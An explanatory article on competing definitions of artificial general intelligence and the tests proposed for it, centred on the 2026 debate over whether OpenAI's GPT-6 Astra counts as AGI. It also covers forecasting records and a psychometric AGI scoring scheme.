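# How far AI is from general intelligence, and which abilities would make it mildly threatening

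## What separates narrow from general AI, and why the line is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of mental work. Narrow AI handles one task or one family of tasks, such as playing chess. Definitions of AGI differ on which people it must match, at which work, and how to measure this. In September 2026 these differences became the subject of a public quarrel.

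On September 3, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The company made no official declaration (Android Authority, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

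Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of the chips on which Astra trained, was less careful. Three days after the launch, he wrote on X that AGI had arrived. His post credited Astra and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips behind it (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasted this with a call the same day from OpenAI's own chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang had also told a podcaster in March that AGI was already here (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). Whatever he meant by AGI, he had declared it before Astra launched, so his September post is poor evidence about Astra.

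The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", a remark quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Two Australian researchers gave fuller objections in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. Anyone with access to the model can test Walsh's prediction, but on Johnson's view no test result could settle the matter until people agree on what they are testing for.

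### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word of a passage. That sounds like a single narrow task, as choosing chess moves is, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it is special. Musser sets out his reasoning in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. To continue any passage well, a model needs grammar and a good deal of knowledge about whatever the passage describes. For example, the last line of a worked sum is much easier to predict for a system that can do the sum. And because people can put almost any request into words, there is no fixed limit to what they can ask of the model. On these grounds Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI already existed.

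An agent is a model that has tools and works through many steps towards a goal. It takes an action, such as clicking a button or running code, looks at the result and chooses the next action. In OpenAI's launch video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

The harness is the software around the model that passes its actions to the computer, brings back the results, and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. How much the model can see can greatly affect its performance. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, ran Astra on a set of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes Astra chose to write, and 99.9% with one that also preserved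 the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

The Next Web attributed this gap to the harness in an article headlined *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That seems half right. Both runs used the same model, so the harness does explain the difference, but the better harness supplied no answers. It let Astra keep its own earlier thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use. The group admits the awkward consequence that better tools can make a system count as more intelligent, which is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

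The old label "narrow" suited Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because it could only play chess. Astra can lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return from a wage statement and help to improve a theorem about prime numbers, so the label no longer fits. But a system can stop being narrow without becoming AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the novelty of recent models as the wide range of contexts in which a single system performs "plausibly", and plausible work can still be wrong or incomplete. Few people now dispute that range, but there is still disagreement about how good the work has to be, and across how much of the range, for a system to count as AGI.

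### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in "complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase and suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which appeared in 2007. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, recount this history and quote the book's definition, which includes some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

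Goertzel and Legg's circle rallied around the term "AGI" when many researchers felt that their field had shrunk to building systems that excelled at single games. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the term in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as an insult to everyone else in the field because it made their work sound frivolous. She also makes the fair point that many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

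The definition of AGI has since narrowed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was for a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. But robots progressed slowly, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how most of the field cut the definition down to tasks that a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones among those. Forrester, a research firm, complains that independent experts keep making the definition more demanding. Some of them may be, but the overall trend over fifty years has been the opposite, and it is much easier to claim that AGI has arrived now that the definition leaves out physical tasks.

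### Four kinds of definition

Current definitions of AGI fall roughly into four groups. Researchers and companies often mix them, which is one reason arguments about it keep repeating without being settled.

**Economic definitions** measure AI by the work it can do, because work can be observed in wages and finished jobs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. His threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money, though he prefers to call the result "transformative AI". Johnson objects to all such definitions because economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the line for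 intelligence would shift whenever those did.

Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI once took an economic approach to AGI, making $100 billion in profits a condition for declaring it. They note that such a clause can reward delay and vagueness even when the technology stays the same. Brockman said at the Astra briefing that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. He instead called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

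**Cognitive definitions** compare AI with the human mind, regardless of what the market will pay for. Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculating the share of people the AI beats in each faculty. "Human-level" could describe a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties or one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, though their abilities would be very different. Other researchers have turned a similar list of mental abilities into a single AGI score.

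The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough data and practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead. ARC Prize, which runs the tests that grew out of his work, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

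Whether Astra is a fast learner depends on whether its training is included. In ARC Prize's games, with the better harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, includes the training. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first. By that standard Astra is a very slow learner, since no person has read a thousandth of what it has. Both measures are legitimate, but the first is more useful for judging whether a finished model can handle a new situation, and Bach's is better for judging whether its makers have understood intelligence.

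The **scientific** view defines general intelligence as the ability to do original research at the level of a human expert, from the hypothesis to the finished experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes a 2016 proposal that the milestone should be a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. OpenAI's Astra has some of the ability this requires. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes its help with a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. Goertzel, who has used Astra in his own work, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The prime-number result is hard to reconcile with that as a general judgement. However, a proof needs no laboratory,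 and running a whole research programme involves more than improving a bound.

The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are old now, but the 69-year gap still matters because the respondents were looking at the same technology.

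The definition of general intelligence also determines what people conclude about a single model. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's games, a clear pass on a test of learning. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of work on a computer. These results do not show that Astra outperforms humans at *most* economically valuable work. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI reported these scores alongside those of other models, not human workers, who would not get full marks either. ARC Prize does not treat its own test as sufficient. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but says it is not claiming that the model is AGI.

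### Levels instead of a line

In 2023 a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a grid, "Levels of AGI", in place of a single line. It rates systems by performance, in six steps from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and by breadth, either narrow or general. The table shows where a chess program and Astra would go. Astra's two placements are a judgement based on its published results, while the group itself placed the 2023 chatbots.

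| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | A modern chess program | |
| Virtuoso | | |
| Expert | | |
| Competent | | GPT-6 Astra, judged by its typical work |
| Emerging | | ChatGPT and Gemini in 2023; GPT-6 Astra, judged by its weakest areas |
| No AI | | |

The chess program is easy to place because it beats every human player and can do nothing else. Astra clearly belongs in the general column, but its row is a matter of opinion. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Astra is far beyond that in mathematics, where it scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that take professional mathematicians hours. Its results on office work are much less impressive. Researchers call this a jagged profile, and no single row describes it. Morris's group also did not specify which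 tasks to use or how many a system must handle to count as general, as Scientific American noted at the time.

Even so, the grid clears up one confusion by separating breadth from performance. Someone who says that AGI has arrived may be talking about either. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, a machine better than any human.

### Why danger is a separate question

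"Mildly threatening" has no official definition, but here it describes a system able to cause or enable serious harm that existing institutions could still contain and repair. This would include an AI that let a small gang shut down a hospital's computers for a week, but not one that no government could stop, which would be a much greater threat.

That meaning does not require generality. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities may come before AGI, however AGI is defined, and they name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as likely areas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written safety policies on this assumption, tying stricter safeguards to particular abilities rather than to a verdict on general intelligence. For example, OpenAI has not officially called Astra AGI, but it has ruled that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning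 it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

Conversely, a system might do most paid mental work, and so count as AGI in the economic sense, without the independent pursuit of goals that worries many safety researchers.

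## Tests named in advance as proof of AGI

To avoid arguing over definitions, people can name a task in advance and agree that any machine able to do it counts as AGI. Such tests have been proposed since 1950. A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which runs the field's research conference, compared the model with a long list of them in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The survey acknowledges that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The tests are still useful because most are concrete enough for a machine to clearly fail them.

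### Conversation, coffee and a degree

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 the average judge would choose correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed that mark in 2025, in five-minute games run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time, so they chose correctly only 27% of the time.

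GPT-4.5 managed this only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used slang. Without that instruction, its rate fell to 36%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, scored 23%, slightly ahead of the far more capable GPT-4o. A five-minute chat therefore seems to test conversational style more than intelligence.

Wozniak's test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's house, hardly needs a judge because success is easy to see. No robot is known to have passed. The state of the art is closer to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a research preview in which language models steer a simulated humanoid through household and industrial tasks.

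Ben Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree under the university's ordinary marking. No robot is known to have done this. Language models do well on many of the exams, but a degree also requires years of attendance, group work and remembering in the third year what was taught in the first. This makes the degree a better test than any exam, though it is very slow to run.

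### Jobs and money

Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed in 2005 that machines should have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably, with employers in effect as the judges. AI has not passed this test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Results from one small office are thin evidence about a whole economy, but they are enough to rule out a complete pass, because Nilsson's full test covers nearly every job.

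In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would research products, find a manufacturer, negotiate and sell, and people would step in only for formalities such as opening a bank account. No AI is known to have done this. One AI-run shop in San Francisco fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu. Suleyman's test is flawed as a measure of general intelligence because nearly all humans would fail it, and a lucky or dishonest system might pass.

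### The Metaculus checklists

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events, so it needs criteria precise enough for its staff to settle a question. It has two checklists for AGI, and each requires a single system to meet every item.

| "Weakly general" AI | Full AGI |
|---|---|
| Converse well enough to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an old Turing-test contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, including images and sound |
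| Get 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret | Average 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with no subject below 75% |
| Reach the top quarter of candidates on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten such exams in training | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
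| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions |

Frontier models can now pass the exam items, but no single system appears to have met either list in full. Some of the remaining requirements have little to do with intelligence. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so nobody awards its silver medal now. A model trained on most of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers, which would disqualify it regardless of its ability at maths. The model car is a more serious obstacle because it requires a robot with good hands.

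Still, Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on criteria like these have dropped from fifty years away to five, as of 2025, even where the criteria include robotics.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The most carefully written test is a bet that Gary Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI manages eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

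Four of the tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two more require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

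A panel acceptable to both men will decide, which can take months. The rules allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. They also allow some tailoring, but not ten completely separate systems. A task does not count as failed just because nobody tried it. For the proofs, a later clarification suggests requiring the correct conversion of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

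The panel has not ruled on anything yet. On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. That was already debatable. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games is at least close to the video-game task, although those games are much smaller than commercial ones. Astra also did the tenth task once, when OpenAI used it to put a major new proof of OpenAI's choosing into checkable form.

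Even so, Marcus has the better side of the bet. Three of the ten tasks are the Pulitzer, the Oscar and the Nobel, so a system that does everything else scores seven and Brundage loses. An early set of 54 forecasters seem to have noticed this, because in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* they gave Marcus an 83% chance. Related forecasts on the site gave AI a 99% chance of handling the novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of handling the proofs.

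### Astra against the whole list

The AGI Society's comparison sets each proposed test beside what Astra had done. The table lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models, for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. The evidence for newer tests is more direct. ARC Prize independently tested Astra on its games, and OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

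The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The missing results weaken any claim that AGI has arrived, because that claim covers the untested dimensions too. They are not evidence that Astra would fail, since it has had no chance to try tasks such as making coffee or attending lectures.

The society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. A company's models may be able to do everything between them even if no single model can. For example, OpenAI's most famous mathematical result of that month came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra formalised and verified it.

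### Predictions about originality

That result was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always behave smoothly, and OpenAI's proof shows that they can break down and produce infinite speeds. The median respondent in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054, but OpenAI's proof came 21 months after the survey.

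In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Math* lists a version of the Riemann proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a successful check in under 48 hours.

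These results have contradicted many confident predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee such progress, in July 2025, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of a solution like the Navier–Stokes one at 7% by December 2027. The mathematician Daniel Litt had bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a top journal, but he conceded by August 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* describes.

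Todd had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. These systems can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out.

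But some claims about originality still hold. Marcus predicted on launch day that Astra would do best where answers can be verified, and a computer can check a proof but not whether a screenplay is good. People also contributed to some of this work. Alpöge is himself a mathematician, and the Clay Institute, which funds the Millennium prizes, has not decided who should get the money for the Riemann hypothesis. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

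### Why passing settles so little

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. The guess was reasonable, since the best human chess players can do many other things. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, later beat Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second.

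*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists computer vision, language understanding and autonomous driving as other tasks where AI made great progress but few people called the best systems generally intelligent. People had assumed that each task needed general ability because humans use general ability to do it, but engineers found a narrower method.

This problem is especially bad for exams. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) points out that we can reasonably expect a student who does well on the bar exam to be a competent lawyer, because the exam was designed to reveal what humans have learned. That inference relies on facts about people, such as their inability to memorise a law library, so it does not carry over to a machine trained on such a library and possibly on the exam questions too.

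Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical version of this point. He defines a system's generality as its average performance over some distribution of tasks:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right]$$

Here $\Pi$ is how well system $A$ does on task $\tau$ with a budget $B$ of time, computing and other resources, and $\mu$ is how often each task comes up. The expression is undefined without a choice of $\mu$, so on this view "general" has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks count.

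Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. Suppose the pass mark is 0.90 and a system scores exactly 0.90. If 1% of the weight moves to tasks that it fails completely, its score drops to 0.891 and it no longer counts as an AGI. The score has barely changed, but the pass mark turns that small drop into a different verdict. This is a good reason to distrust pass-or-fail tests, but not to conclude that generality is an illusion.

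His last result is that no program can correctly certify AGI in every case. This is true but not very worrying. The same theorem rules out a program that can always tell whether another program will ever print the letter "a", yet people still find out what particular programs do.

A more practical remedy is to keep the test secret. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The judge can design any experience and does not reveal it beforehand to the AI or the human it competes with. That makes it much harder to prepare a narrow solution, though a few judges can think of only a limited number of experiences. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

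### Do the critics move the goalposts?

This makes it easy for sceptics to declare after every success that the task was never a good test. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing so, saying that Marcus helped to write one definition of AGI, then answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The criticism of the tasks is fair. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* treats the intelligence of an "average, unremarkable human being" as enough, and average people do not write Pulitzer-calibre books, which is one of the tasks.

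The first half is wrong about the dates. Marcus and Brundage published their tasks in December 2024, twenty months before Astra and before the definition that Marcus supposedly abandoned for them. They drew the tasks from proposals Marcus had made in 2023 and 2024, so the standard has not changed, though it may be a poor one.

Dropping a test after a machine passes it can also be reasonable, if the critic can say what narrower method the machine used. That was easy for Deep Blue but is harder for the proofs of 2026. The best candidate is a huge search with automatic checking, since OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. That might explain why AI systems succeeded at mathematics before office work. It does not make them narrow in the way Deep Blue was, because a search still needs something that can think of a promising construction.

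### No fire alarm

Without a decisive test, people would have to recognise AGI's approach in some other way, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of AI, argued in 2017 that they will not. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care.

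Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish influenced the students more than doubt about the smoke did. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people leave when an alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will laugh at them for leaving. He expects no equivalent event that would make it respectable for everyone to say AGI is close, so people who wait for one are likely to wait too long.

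Yudkowsky did not think experts could fill the gap either. He recalled that Wilbur Wright, two years before he flew, expected powered flight to be fifty years away. At a conference where a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the *least* impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. The question is clever because someone who understands the limits of a technology should be able to name something just beyond them.

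After a silence, two panellists tried to answer. One said that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. Programs reached 90% in 2019, so that forecast was right by a few months at best. The other chose a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. That test has held up much better, and in November 2026 Artificial Analysis still included a "fragile dishwasher" bonus task for its simulated robot.

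A few people now answer this sort of question publicly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists pairs of tasks in five areas, with AI estimated to have about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. The easier tasks included playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests.

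Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts is a wider check on Yudkowsky's pessimism. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen. One forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* fits that pattern. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem during 2025, and he was wrong by about eight months.

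Todd had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some motive to find that progress was fast, but he also reports his own forecasting errors. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of the same year, and AI had reached 53% a year before that. He blames his habit of forecasting midway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. His forecasts improved after he corrected this.

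That last detail counts against Yudkowsky's view, because if better use of a trend line improves forecasts, experts are not simply blind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* supports this more optimistic view. The median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on several other tests, though 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or GDP so far.

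So people can extrapolate test scores fairly well. They are much worse at judging what a given score will mean in practice, and this is where Yudkowsky's argument holds up best. Hardly anyone who saw scores on maths tests rising, for example, concluded that AI would soon resolve famous conjectures.

On Yudkowsky's account, people would keep arguing about whether AI has crossed the threshold even if it had, so the continuing arguments are not evidence either way. Huxiu is therefore wrong to conclude that AI has not crossed it on the grounds that the arguments would have stopped.

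Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects unaided or automating more than half of AI research. A trigger can serve this purpose without proving that AGI has arrived, as long as enough people agree beforehand that nobody will look foolish for acting on it.

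## Scoring AI against the range of human mental abilities

No single task captures human intelligence, so psychologists give people many short tests of different abilities and look at the pattern of results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes testing AI in the same way. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100%. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, led the group of 33 researchers, which included Gary Marcus.

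### From a theory of intelligence to a score

The group started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human mental abilities. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who are good at repeating a list of digits are usually good at repeating a list of words, which suggests that both tests draw on the same ability. Based on a century of such studies, the theory sorts abilities into three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The designers of nearly all major IQ tests now follow it.

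Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a weight of 10%, and left out physical skills. They then split each ability into narrower ones worth a few points each, usually with a pass mark. For example, to earn the 2% for common sense, a system must score more than 85% on a test of everyday physical knowledge and more than 80% on a test of everyday morality. Another 1% comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the system must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, using only feedback on its guesses, and abandon that rule when it changes without warning. It passes with fewer than 15 errors.

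The group describes tasks without requiring a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This should keep the score from going out of date, but it also means two graders can reach different totals.

The score does not measure danger. Hendrycks and colleagues define separate milestones for "pandemic AI", which could engineer a new pathogen, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or banks. Either may come before or after AGI.

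### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The group scored two OpenAI models, with a maximum of 10 points in each domain.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to essays and long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
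| Working memory | Holding text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days or weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
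| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are out of date, since GPT-5 came out more than a year before Astra. But they measured the jagged profile, which had been only an impression before. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. Ten of the thirty points it gained over GPT-4 were for sight and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 that the group scored lacked completely.

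The pass marks make the profile look more jagged than it is. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, which requires a system to pass several tests, including SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning with a pass mark of 80%. Hendrycks's co-author Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, up from 43.8% for an OpenAI model of the year before, while people average 88.9%. An improvement like that adds nothing to the total until the model passes, so the total could stay flat for a year and then jump when several near misses become passes.

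No official score for a 2026 model seems to exist. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Todd still relied on the 57% figure that year in *Do we already have AGI?*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress by this definition, but that is not the same as a domain-by-domain profile of a new model.

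Astra would probably now earn the point for card sorting, because Hendrycks and colleagues relate that test to the unfamiliar games on which Astra scored 99.9%. Vision has improved too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* describes a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did consistently well on many image tasks, but Google's Gemini models did not.

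The famous proofs of 2026 would not raise the AGI score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, where the hardest questions are multivariable calculus and problems from school competitions. This limit is reasonable in a test of generality, since most well-educated adults cannot do research mathematics. But it means that a system can become far more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, while its AGI score stays the same.

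### The missing memory

To test memory storage, a grader shows the system something new, such as a set of named faces, a short story or an invented cipher. The grader then asks about it in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with tools such as web search switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on these tests because neither model keeps learning after training.

A zero for memory storage lowers a model's score by only ten points, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this gap is perhaps the most important one, and they compare it to amnesia. A model that scored 90% overall but zero for storage would still be "functionally impaired", because its users would have to explain everything again in each session. Henning, in *Continual Learning*, gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Even if it could see, plan and move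 perfectly well, it would overwater some plants and let others dry out.

Other strengths can hide a model's lack of long-term memory for a while. Developers often rely on its large working memory instead, loading a whole project into the context window, which is the text a model can see at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". It is expensive, and they argue that it fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. They similarly criticize web search, which can hide a model's unreliable recall of facts. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a factual quiz taken without the internet, while a model must invent fewer than 5% to pass.

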